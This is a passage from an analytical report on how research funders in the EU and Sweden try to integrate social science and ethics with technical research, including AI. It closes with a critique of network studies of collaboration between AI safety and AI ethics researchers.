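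EFFECT, the example from food and farming, fits the word better. Economists, lawyers and political scientists worked with ecologists and agricultural scientists to design contracts that pay farmers to protect the environment. Each side needed the other, since a contract that farmers will sign is useless if it doesn't help wildlife.

Ethics was a small part of the SSH contribution. Economics and political science each supplied 17% of the SSH experts in 2018, and business and marketing supplied 11%. The humanities and arts, which in this classification include philosophy and ethics, supplied 5%. Another 18% did no research on the project and worked on tasks such as management and publicity. The SSH budget share is not comparable with the 5% that the US genome institute reserves for ethics research, because much of the European money paid for economists, marketing experts and communications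 staff.

The figures are also lowest in the fields closest to laboratory work. In the part of the programme covering nanotechnology, advanced materials, biotechnology and manufacturing, only 33% of flagged projects had good integration in 2018, or 14% under the stricter thresholds.

Some critics thought the Commission asked social researchers the wrong questions. An early review of the programme, summarised in CORDIS's *Report on integration of Social Sciences and Humanities in Horizon 2020 published*, found that the social aspects of topics mostly concerned matters such as consumer behaviour, public perceptions, user preferences and business models. *Recommendations and Measures to Maximise IDR Impact on Society* (Sessa and Galvini, 2021) cites a complaint from ALLEA, a federation of European academies, about "off-putting language" in the calls. A philosopher who wants to study whether a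 technology is worth having may see little point in applying under a topic about how to market it.

### Other ways of measuring

EASSH has tried to measure what projects produced, and found much less integration than the Commission did. The Commission found fair or good integration in 51% of flagged health projects in Horizon 2020. EASSH's *SSH integration analysis* (2024) used the Commission's own software to classify projects by their summaries, and found that only 23% had an SSH focus. About 4% of the publications from these projects were in SSH fields.

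EASSH campaigns for more social science in EU programmes, so it has an interest in showing that there is too little. Its publication measure is also seriously flawed because it classifies articles by journal. If a sociologist and a surgeon publish a joint paper in a surgical journal, it counts as medicine, so the measure would miss some of the best integrated work. It would also give a higher score when sociologists worked separately from the surgeons and published in sociology journals.

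Still, the gap between 51% and 4% suggests that many of the partners in the Commission's figures contributed little published social research. That may be appropriate if their job was to run workshops or manage the project, but it is a reason not to count their presence as integration.

EASSH concludes that flagging increases integration, since 4% of publications from flagged health projects were in SSH fields, compared with less than 2% across all health projects. However, officials flagged topics because they expected social research to be relevant, so some of the difference would probably have existed without the flag.

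### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, included social researchers from the start. It was one of two EU research "flagships", very large partnerships planned to last ten years. The neuroscientist Henry Markram originally promoted it as a way to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. It later focused on building computing tools and data services for brain research.

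Ethics and Society was one of the project's original divisions, alongside those for neuroscience, computing and robotics. Its philosophers and social scientists did their own research, consulted the public and helped the project comply with ethics rules. The scientific divisions also appointed ethics rapporteurs, so the ethicists had a named contact in each. These arrangements were a much firmer basis for regular communication than a flag on a funding topic.

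The division could advise the scientists but had little power over them. In 2018 it published an opinion on possible political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research, which a laboratory studying mice might otherwise never discuss. Such an opinion can prompt a project to train its staff or examine its partnerships more carefully, but it does not oblige a scientist to abandon an experiment.

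The project's handling of medical data looks more like a technical decision shaped by ethics, but it is weak evidence that the Ethics and Society division changed the technology. The project's platform for studying hospital records left patients' data on the hospitals' servers and gave researchers only combined results. An ethicist would probably recommend this design, but so would a hospital's lawyer, especially after the EU's new data protection law took effect in 2018.

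The most important challenge to the Human Brain Project came from other neuroscientists. In July 2014, after the project's leaders had removed cognitive neuroscience from the core plan, hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising its narrow scientific aims and its management. Mediation followed, and the project reorganised its management. The ethics division could not easily have led such a challenge because, like the US genome project's ethics programme, it depended on the project for its money.

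### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe replaced Horizon 2020 for 2021 to 2027, and RRI largely disappeared as a single policy. Meier and Byland, writing during the preparations for Horizon Europe, found that the Commission was promoting the six keys separately and moving most of its work on science and society under the heading of "open science". The separation was a loss for anyone who valued the broader idea of RRI, but separate keys were easier to turn into precise rules.

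The rule on gender equality plans evidently led organisations to produce documents quickly, but someone still had to check them. From 2022, public bodies, universities and research organisations needed a plan to be eligible for funding. Most research organisations in EU countries had no such plan in 2021. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that by January 2025, 81% of applications from organisations covered by the rule declared one. But when officials checked a random sample of funded organisations, they found deficiencies in 59% of the plans and began to terminate the grants of three organisations.

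The Commission kept the flags for social research and used them more widely, but it did not apply such a strict rule. ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration* (2025) summarises the first monitoring figures for Horizon Europe's main collaborative section, which cover 2021 to 2023. About 40% of topics had a flag, and these topics received €7.2 billion, or 41% of the budget, compared with 33% under Horizon 2020. About 88% of the projects included an SSH partner, and 22% of all partners were from these fields. The last two figures are close to those for 2018, but the Commission had changed both its method and the programme's structure, so the comparison cannot show whether integration improved.

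EASSH's *SSH integration* (2025) reports that the share of publications in SSH fields rose only from 7.13% in Horizon 2020 to 7.51% in Horizon Europe. In health, it rose from 2.04% to 2.99%. A year earlier, using project summaries, EASSH had found that the share of flagged health projects with a social focus fell from 23% to 13%. The two measures point in opposite directions for health, and neither supports a confident claim about the trend. The safer conclusion is that a large increase in flagged funding has not yet produced a comparable increase in published social research.

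The 2025 interim evaluation covers the whole of Horizon Europe, including grants for which researchers choose their own subject, and its figures are lower. By August 2024, 27.3% of topics had a flag and 9.5% of funded projects counted as SSH projects. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation said that projects included social scientists but did not always use their methods. Others complained that the Commission involved social researchers too late, after largely deciding what the calls would say.

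Coordinators of projects on culture and society were more positive, telling the evaluators that the policy had helped social researchers to work in scientific fields they would not otherwise have entered. Coordinators of projects on digital technology, industry and space thought the Commission should concentrate on particular types of project. Foreign experts had given Genome Canada similar advice.

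A speaker presenting the Commission's monitoring results at a 2025 conference on human values (proceedings on an Aalborg University website) said that for integration to work, projects need, among other things, a clear common objective, time to build mutual understanding, and "strong interdependence between disciplines". A flag can encourage an engineer to invite an economist, but it can't make either depend on the other's results. For that, the Commission would have to write the research topic so that neither could address it alone.

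With its "Societal Readiness" pilots in climate, energy and mobility, the European Commission is trying to ask more of research teams. Each team receives a set of questions based on RRI and must report on how it has dealt with them, a requirement similar to the societal development plan that Kania and Bucksch proposed. In a 2026 call, the Commission asks for a study comparing these pilots with topics that have only an SSH flag. The study must include interviews with project members about concerns and experiences that never reached the official documents. The comparison could show whether a required report does more than a flag, although the Commission chose the pilot topics, so they may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Some national AI funders have gone further and made collaboration a condition of the grant.

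### The next programme

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034. According to EASSH, Article 5 of the proposal again commits the EU to integrating the social sciences and humanities. But the proposal mentions societal challenges only in its smallest section, "Society", whose €7.6 billion would also have to pay for several other things. EASSH wants the Commission to include societal challenges in the sections on industrial competitiveness too, and to have a better way of measuring integration before the first calls open. If the Commission keeps these challenges in one section, social researchers will have their own budget, but a materials scientist applying for industrial funding will have less reason to seek out a social researcher.

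## Sweden's two parallel AI programmes

Since 2019 Sweden has had two large AI research programmes, one for engineers and computer scientists and one for social scientists and humanists. The two held no joint competition for research money until April 2026, by which time the technical programme had run several with biologists and materials scientists. This resembles a natural experiment, because one AI programme dealt with three possible partners on different terms. But nobody chose the partners at random, and materials scientists differ from philosophers in many ways besides how their funders treated them.

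### Two programmes and their donors

The Wallenberg Foundations are 16 non-profit foundations linked to a Swedish family. In May 2015 one of them, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, announced SEK 1.8 billion for research on autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The programme later added software and AI, and is now called the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, or WASP. WASP's account of its first ten years gives a budget of SEK 6.5 billion until 2031, or very roughly €600 million. By April 2025 it had admitted more than 740 doctoral students and recruited 75 researchers internationally.

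Two other Wallenberg foundations, which mainly support the social sciences and the humanities, fund WASP-HS ("Humanity and Society"). Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society at IEI and TEMA* calls WASP-HS "an independent and parallel programme to WASP" that maintains a close dialogue with it. Umeå University hosts WASP-HS, and Linköping hosts WASP. The foundations first planned to spend up to SEK 660 million between 2019 and 2028. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS* now gives SEK 765 million for 2019 to 2031.

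That sum equals about 12% of WASP's budget, whereas the US genome institute spends about 5% of its budget on ethics research. WASP-HS has about 250 researchers and doctoral students, who study subjects such as political communication, algorithms in the workplace and consumers' trust in AI. Sweden therefore had plenty of social research on AI for engineers to use.

### What they shared before the joint call

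The widest link between the programmes is a shared ethics course, the only course that is compulsory for every WASP doctoral student. It could introduce hundreds of engineers to questions they would not otherwise study. But it requires only contact between the programmes, and a student who passes may never speak to a WASP-HS researcher again.

The donors also paid the two programmes to work together on teaching. Nordin (2022) reports in *WASP-ED to Make Swedish Universities at the Forefront of AI Education* that the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation gave them SEK 18.6 million to develop AI education at Swedish universities. That was more than twice what the donors later offered for joint research. The education programme gave staff on both sides a common task, but it did not require a WASP laboratory to discuss its research with anyone.

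Other contact was voluntary. In 2025 the programmes held a joint summer school on resilience and regulation. They arranged a joint conference for May 2026, nearly six weeks before applications for the first joint call were due. The timing was sensible because researchers who met there might then apply together, as some did in the Harvard experiment.

Some researchers collaborated without a joint call. One of the first 16 WASP-HS projects, based at Linköping, examined whether people can have relationships with robots that involve trust, empathy and accountability. It brought together robot designers, computer scientists and scholars who study technology in society. They planned to follow three robots still in design or early testing: a tutor at Uppsala University, an interviewer at the Stockholm company Furhat, and an elder-care robot at Örebro University. Furhat's head of research advised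 the project.

This was a good moment to bring in social researchers, because the designers could still change the robot's voice or script if older people in Örebro found its manner patronising. However, Linköping University describes the team's plans and does not report a change to any of the robots. It also does not say whether WASP paid for work in the laboratories concerned, so the project is better evidence of voluntary joint work between social researchers and engineers than of integration between the two programmes.

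The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation says that "several" WASP-HS researchers collaborate with WASP or with a third Wallenberg programme in the life sciences, but it does not give a number. The foundation was writing to promote WASP-HS, so it probably would have given the number if it were impressive.

### The count that would settle it

A list of papers co-written by WASP and WASP-HS researchers would show much more. In 2023 WASP-HS paid for a study that came close to producing one. Uppsala University's *Mapping of Research withing the Program WASP-HS* describes a SEK 250,000 project covering 2019 to 2022. The researchers took publications from SwePub, a Swedish database of academic work, and recorded their subjects, languages, outlets, authors' institutions, and national and international co-authorship.

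None of those categories identifies a co-author from WASP. If a WASP-HS ethnographer and a WASP engineer at Linköping wrote a paper together, it would not count as a national collaboration, because they share an institution. A paper by two WASP-HS lawyers, one in Lund and one in Stockholm, would count as one, even though no engineer worked on it. The period is also too short to be a fair test, because the first doctoral students had barely had time to finish their theses by 2022.

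WASP's own statistics also lack a figure for co-authors from WASP-HS. Of the 2,242 publications they cover from 2016 to 2023, 48% had international co-authors and 25% had co-authors from industry. WASP found these publications through ORCID, a system of personal identifiers for researchers, and its staff could presumably match the same records against a list of WASP-HS members in a few days. This count would miss collaborations that never lead to a joint paper, but it would give a baseline for judging whether the joint call made a difference.

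### The terms of the 2026 call

WASP (2026) announced the "first-ever joint call" on 1 April. The two programmes offered SEK 8 million for two to four projects lasting one or two years. A WASP investigator and a WASP-HS investigator had to submit each proposal together, and both had to take an active part in the work.

In the full terms, WASP (2026) suggested embedding researchers in either direction. A social scientist or humanist could join a WASP group to study the social and human consequences of its technology, or WASP researchers could join a WASP-HS group to develop new AI methods for the humanities and social sciences. The second arrangement would have suited a historian who wanted software to read eighteenth-century parish registers. Such a project could be excellent joint work and might give the AI researchers an interesting technical problem, but it need not involve ethics or affect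 any other AI system.

WASP offered up to SEK 6 million and WASP-HS up to SEK 2 million, so the largest possible project would receive three times as much for its technical side as for its social side. The WASP money could pay only for postdoctoral researchers in existing WASP groups, while the WASP-HS money could go towards the salaries of WASP-HS investigators. One advantage of this arrangement is that a postdoc hired for the project has more time for it than a professor who has many other projects. But the programmes changed the spending rules on 4 June, 13 days before the deadline, which may have been awkward for teams that had already agreed on a budget.

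Applicants had to collaborate, but collaboration counted for little in the assessment. The main criteria were scientific quality, feasibility, the merits of the applicants and their environment, and the project's likely impact on both research communities. Interdisciplinary potential was among the secondary factors that the programmes would "also consider", along with data sharing and gender balance. A strong AI proposal with a minimal social component could therefore have done well. The programmes pay the grants in arrears, against reported costs, so they could withhold money from a team that had stopped working together, but the terms don't make payment depend on evidence of joint work.

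The programmes planned to tell applicants the result in September 2026, and the preferred start date for projects was 1 November, so it is too early to look for changed technical decisions.

The sums are tiny beside the programmes' budgets. The whole call equals 0.12% of WASP's budget and 1.2% of the original maximum for WASP-HS, or about 1% of the current one. WASP is contributing 0.09% of its budget to the call and WASP-HS 0.26%. The call could pay for a handful of postdocs in a programme that has admitted hundreds of doctoral students.

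### Joint calls with biologists and materials scientists

WASP started working with the life sciences much earlier, in partnership with DDLS, a national programme on data-driven life science run by the research centre SciLifeLab. WASP's *research projects* lists 15 two-year projects from their first joint call, in 2021, and 13 from their second, in 2022. In one project, a biologist and a computer scientist used data from more than 1,000 spider silk glands to look for what makes natural silk strong, and planned to test the answer by spinning artificial fibres. The biologist needed help finding patterns in the data, and the computer scientist got an unusual dataset and a physical test of her predictions.

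The programmes then offered larger grants, called NEST projects, for "novelty, excellence, synergy and teams". SciLifeLab's *Call for Joint WASP and DDLS NESTs* offered each team up to SEK 3 million a year for five years from each programme. WASP reported three awards of SEK 30 million. In April 2026, three weeks after the call with WASP-HS opened, SciLifeLab's *DDLS and WASP joint call for research projects 2026* invited applications for a third round of smaller projects.

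WASP took a similar path with WISE, the Wallenberg programme on materials science for sustainability. Their first joint call, in about 2023, was for start-up projects. In September 2024 they opened two more calls, one for small pilot projects and one for large projects by teams ready for them. WASP announced in April 2025 that five of the 28 applications for large projects had succeeded. In the next round, the two programmes received 43 applications and funded four (WASP, 2026). The four projects' subjects include batteries, hydrogen sensors and the destruction of PFAS, a group of persistent pollutants.

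| Programmes and opening date | Total offered or awarded | Projects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP-HS and DDLS, 2022 | SEK 1.5 million | 3 | 12–15 months |
| WASP and WISE pilots, 2024 | SEK 10 million | 10 planned | 1 year |
| WASP and WISE large projects, 2024 | SEK 100 million | 5 | 4–5 years |
| WASP and WISE large projects, 2026 | SEK 95.3 million | 4 | 4–5 years |
| WASP and WASP-HS, 2026 | SEK 8 million | 2–4 planned | 1–2 years |

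Each large round with WISE was worth about 12 times as much as the call with WASP-HS. Across the two rounds, WASP itself contributed nearly SEK 98 million, 16 times the most it offered for joint projects with WASP-HS. In the 2026 call with WISE, WASP also required the main investigators to give at least 20% of their time to the project, while the call with WASP-HS required active participation without setting a minimum.

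The comparison with the large projects is somewhat unfair, because WASP and WISE did not start with SEK 100 million either. The directors of WISE said that many of the researchers who won large grants in 2025 had already worked together in pilots. A WASP-HS project can receive two to four times as much as a 2024 pilot and last up to twice as long. If WASP and WASP-HS are at the pilot stage, a bigger call could follow in a couple of years. A small grant also pays for more of the work in ethnography than in battery research, where teams may need expensive equipment.

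In the meantime, the programmes may have missed a chance to work together on synthetic medical data. In the 2022 call with DDLS, WASP co-funded a project at Lund University to create artificial records of patients with diseases such as Alzheimer's. Researchers could share these records without breaking the legal and ethical rules that protect real patients. WASP-HS was funding its own research on synthetic medical data, including a project on fairness. Whether artificial patients represent real ones fairly matters to both groups, and the Lund team could most easily have acted on advice while it was building its models. The researchers may have talked to each other anyway, but the Lund project lists only its two investigators, both from the technical or medical side.

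### Why the humanities waited longest

The distance between the fields probably explains some of the delay. A battery researcher has measurements that a machine-learning group can analyse, and both can see whether the battery lasts longer. A sociologist who studies how nurses respond to a diagnostic system can help its designers, but much of WASP's research is mathematics or software only distantly related to such uses. The WASP researchers who could gain most from WASP-HS are those whose systems deal directly with the public, and they are only part of the programme.

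Despite this distance, WASP-HS held a joint call with the life science programme DDLS. In summer 2022, SciLifeLab's *WASP-HS and DDLS joint call for seed-money* (2022) invited proposals led by one researcher from each programme. SciLifeLab's *First call joint call for seed-money between WASP-HS and DDLS* lists three winning projects, which received SEK 500,000 each. One examined the technical and ethical aspects of using computer simulations in organ donation, and another examined how to regulate AI that diagnoses orthopaedic problems. The third compared the diversity of languages with that of species and had little to do with ethics. WASP-HS held this call almost four years before it opened one with Sweden's main AI programme.

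WASP-HS also had to build much of its own field. Its 2019 plans included a graduate school for up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research groups and posts for 12 visiting professors. Placing researchers in WASP laboratories would have been difficult until they had been hired. WASP was six years old when it held its first call with DDLS, and WASP-HS was about seven when it held its first with WASP, so the wait looks fairly ordinary. However, the small DDLS call suggests that WASP-HS could have held a similar call with WASP in 2022.

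WASP-HS's age is a weaker explanation. The programme was two years old when WASP first partnered with DDLS and about four when WASP first partnered with WISE. It had already funded 16 projects by the time of the DDLS partnership, so WASP's managers could have included it as a third partner in either case.

The remaining explanation is the managers' priorities, for which the evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. WASP's list of milestones for its first decade includes the start of its collaborations with DDLS and WISE and agreements with several foreign universities, but no collaboration with WASP-HS. Its board consists of university leaders and representatives of Swedish industry, whose interest in battery research is more obvious than their interest in sociology. The joint call came 15 months after Amy Loutfi became WASP's director, though this may be a coincidence. The managers of WASP-HS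 may also have preferred to stay independent, since this helps researchers to criticise a technology whose development the same family of foundations is funding.

The Wallenberg Foundations made joint work easier by reserving money for it. WASP says in the terms of the 2026 call that the foundations had "earmarked funding for such joint efforts in their donation", but does not say when. If they earmarked the money at the start, managers left it unused for seven years. If they did so when they extended WASP-HS to 2031, the managers may have acted quite promptly. Either way, the earmark did not produce collaboration until managers used it to fund a call with a deadline.

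The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation also reserved money for a technical partnership, between WASP and DDLS, although biologists and computer scientists had excellent reasons to collaborate without it. Danica Kragic, who chaired one of WASP's research groups, said of getting mathematicians and computer scientists to work together that it "would not have happened without WASP". She had an interest in giving the programme credit, but those two fields are closer to each other than engineering is to philosophy. WASP's managers seem to have thought that most collaborations across fields needed dedicated money, and to have provided it for the humanities last and in the smallest amount. The Swedish record is therefore poor evidence that ethics is uniquely hard to integrate.

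The donors are now expanding their separate funding for the social sciences and humanities. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *The Wallenberg Foundations award SEK 2.5 billion to a research program* (2026) announces a new programme in these fields, which will receive SEK 2.4 billion through 2039 and pay for 275 doctoral students, 100 postdoctoral researchers and about 50 career-track posts. Peter Wallenberg Jr, who chairs two of the three foundations involved, said that these fields had been underfunded for years. The foundation gives the rapid rise of AI as a reason to look beyond technology, natural science and medicine. It also promises close collaboration with those disciplines but sets out no joint calls or reserved money for this, so the programme's managers will have to decide how much collaboration takes place.

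## AI safety, ethics and capabilities research: who works with whom

WASP and WASP-HS share a family of donors, but elsewhere AI capabilities, safety and ethics research have largely separate sources of money. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to prevent dangerous or uncontrolled behaviour, including a future system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. Ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and social harm, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women. No common funder requires the three fields to work together, so any collaboration between them is mostly voluntary.

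### Who pays

Companies pay for most of the research that makes leading AI systems more capable, and for much of the safety research on those systems. They also give smaller amounts to outsiders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* describes OpenAI's grant to a research network whose teams keep control of their conclusions. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits for community services, the arts and journalism rather than research on ethics.

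Philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe fund much of the safety research outside companies. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million for AI projects.

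Some AI safety funding depends on the success of capabilities research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as funders exposed to a fall in those companies' value, and suspects that other major donors are exposed too. According to Manifund, a funding platform that publishes a digest of safety funders, Coefficient Giving arranged to donate certain investments to a malaria charity so that it would have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies it funds.

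Ethics and public-interest research relies more on general-purpose foundations and public research councils. Strauss, Moure and colleagues thank the Sloan and McGovern foundations and the Omidyar Network in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Laufer, Jain and colleagues thank the MacArthur Foundation and the US National Science Foundation in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022). These are project grants spread across many funders, so their total is much harder to establish than the size of one safety grant.

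### Homophily and chance

Researchers who study collaboration often measure homophily as the share of collaborations that link members of the same group. This share means little unless we know what it would be if collaborators were paired at random.

Suppose six safety researchers and four ethics researchers have formed 20 partnerships, 16 of them within one field. Homophily, the share of partnerships within a field, is then 80%. Ten people can form 45 pairs, of which 15 contain two safety researchers, six contain two ethics researchers and 24 contain one of each. If people chose partners at random, about 47% of partnerships (21 of 45) would be within a field. The 80% in this example is much higher, so something is keeping the fields apart.

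Now suppose nine of the ten work on safety and one on ethics. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 contain two safety researchers. Choosing collaborators at random would therefore produce 80% homophily, so that figure would not be evidence of a divide.

Researchers use a null model, a randomised version of the real network, to estimate how much division would arise by chance. One method keeps all the partnerships and randomly shuffles the "safety" and "ethics" labels among people. Another keeps each person's number of partners but changes who the partners are. Researchers repeat the process many times and check how often the random networks are as divided as the real one.

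### Roytburg and Miller's network

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used both methods in the first large measurement of the gap between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers whose main subject was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

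In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separated researchers, counting each co-authorship link as one step. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are insular and that contact between them depends on a few bridge authors.

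They report that homophily was significantly higher than in their random networks, and their other percentages allow a rough estimate of the chance level. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If every link joins two people from these two groups, about 47% of links were within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between the two. If everyone had kept the same number of partners but chosen them at random, about 51% of links would have been within a field rather than 83%, so the separation is large on these labels.

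### Problems with the labels

Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics labels are less reliable than their arithmetic, because they assigned the labels by counting keywords, some of them very broad. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" count towards safety, while "transparency" counts towards ethics. A study that tests a hiring program for bias could therefore count as partly about safety. In the author network, 51.0% of people matched both keyword lists.

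Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each of these mixed authors to one field when calculating their homophily figure. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so someone whose papers match only safety terms cannot have written one with someone whose papers match only ethics terms. Any link between the two fields must therefore involve at least one mixed author. This makes it hard to accept Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations were between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

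Shared keywords also make co-authors look more alike. When an ethicist and an engineer write a paper together about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing the intended task, both their records gain the same safety keyword. The study is then less likely to count their partnership as a link between the fields. Shuffling the labels cannot correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote.

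The boundary between AI safety and ethics also depends on how research is labelled. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counts articles from 2017 to 2022, includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias in AI safety. By that definition, a fairness researcher who worked with a specialist in model reliability would be collaborating within one field.

A divide between the fields is one possible explanation for the five-step result. Another is that ethics researchers seem to work in smaller, more scattered groups, which would put them many steps from researchers in either field. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, and ethics researchers were less likely to be within five steps of each other than of a safety researcher. At seven steps, the difference between pairs from the same field and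 pairs from different fields was no longer statistically significant.

The finding about bridge authors is weaker still. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration doesn't depend on who works on safety or ethics. In many co-authorship networks, a few prolific people connect the others. The abstract also attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but the supporting table counts *authors*. Roytburg and Miller (2026) repeat the wording in the published version.

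Roytburg and Miller have probably detected a real tendency for people to work with others on the same subject. The 83.1% figure is a poor measure of that tendency's strength, and it is weak evidence of whether technical people work with social researchers, because the ethics side already contains both. The sample includes 814 papers from a conference where lawyers and computer scientists publish on fairness. If a lawyer and a computer scientist wrote a paper together, it would usually count as a collaboration within ethics, and so as evidence of separation.

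### How the fields treat each other in print

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at the content of papers instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they included preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

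A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it brought the two fields' ideas together. Treating 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
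| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers the model could score. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, which seems too harsh for many of these papers. An engineer who writes about keeping a robot upright on an unfamiliar floor has little reason to discuss discrimination. The 131 papers (3.7%) that scored high on integration are more informative. To score a 3, a paper had to argue explicitly that the two fields' concerns were connected.

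The model's scores are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. They also checked only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged. If the model misjudged 1% of all the papers in that class, it missed about 34, more than the whole confrontation category.

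Even so, according to the study, researchers in both fields work on several of the same problems. Both groups want to understand why a model gives a particular answer. Ethics researchers may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while safety researchers may want to inspect the model's internal workings for signs of trouble. Both groups also doubt that standard tests measure what they are supposed to, and worry about weak regulation and the misuse of AI.

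Safety and ethics researchers can do harm by working separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measures only toxicity would consider such a method a success, and a fairness researcher might discover the bias after release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint studies of how one field's safeguards affect the other's.

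Few papers report joint technical work of this kind. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand attacks or unfamiliar conditions, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers from the two fields mostly work together on which values AI should follow and who should govern it, and answering those questions need not change how anyone builds a model.

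### Safety and capabilities researchers

Neither study covers capabilities research, so neither can show whether safety researchers are closer than ethics researchers to the people who build AI. Some indirect evidence suggests they are. Strauss and colleagues classified research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About one in six company papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight university papers.

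Company researchers concentrated on testing models and on alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend. They often align a model by training it further on human feedback, which also makes it more useful to customers. Safety and capabilities researchers in a company are therefore likely to need the same models and computers, and sometimes the same colleagues. An ethicist at a university may have none of these. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic.

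Working for the same company does not guarantee integration. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. He found none on the safety of interactions between AI systems, although DeepMind had published general research on such interactions. In that area, capabilities research apparently went ahead without any published safety research to match it.

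Doctoral students in social science have also mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The three companies published the most papers but collaborated less with other institutions than universities did. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who were best placed to connect others. Most of them had moved between universities, companies and nonprofits in mid-career. This pattern suggests that job changes connect institutions that otherwise rarely collaborate, although the students chose the papers by hand and critics said the sample was too small.

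This evidence does not include a count of papers that safety and capabilities researchers wrote together. Such a count would be difficult because one person may do both kinds of work and one paper may serve both purposes. How companies organise their teams probably matters more than what they publish, especially as Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep their findings private.

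### Fairness research and FAccT

The best example of voluntary integration in AI is research on fairness in machine learning. Computer scientists took up questions that lawyers and philosophers had studied for much longer, such as when a difference between groups amounts to discrimination. They did this without a funder forcing them, because courts, employers and hospitals were beginning to use software in decisions about people. Since 2018 many of these researchers have met at a conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency).

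Laufer and colleagues classified 61.3% of the papers from the conference's first four years as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law, with some papers in more than one category. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, who gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines. Only 60 of the 918 people they approached replied, and those who liked the conference were probably more likely to reply. The researchers are affiliated with the conference and generally think well of it.

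This is clear evidence of contact, and of more contact than is usual when nobody requires it. It is weaker evidence of joint work, because the figures classify papers rather than teams of authors. For example, a computer scientist can bring legal ideas into computing by reading some discrimination law and writing a paper alone.

The computer scientists also favoured questions that suited their methods, as often happens in voluntary collaboration. Fairness was a subject of 69% of the papers, but most of these dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few with whether a procedure was fair. An engineer can easily write code to compare how often a bank approves loans for men and for women, but it is much harder to program what counts as a proper hearing for someone who was refused. Some respondents complained that papers tended to be about improving a questionable technology instead of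 whether anyone should use it.

The conference changed some technical research. Engineers developed ways to measure unfair outcomes, balance fairness against accuracy and explain a model's decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also credit ethics research with model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance. AI companies have adopted these, although Strauss and colleagues think the cards give outsiders too little information. In this report's terms, the two fields produced shared output and some technical decisions changed, at least about what to measure and disclose.

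There is less evidence that the research changed the systems people encounter. Only 23 of the papers, about 10%, used original real-world data, and many relied on a few public datasets about income, credit and criminal defendants. Respondents generally thought the conference had less practical effect than it should. They thought its effect was greatest in criminal justice and hiring, and smallest in education and online advertising.

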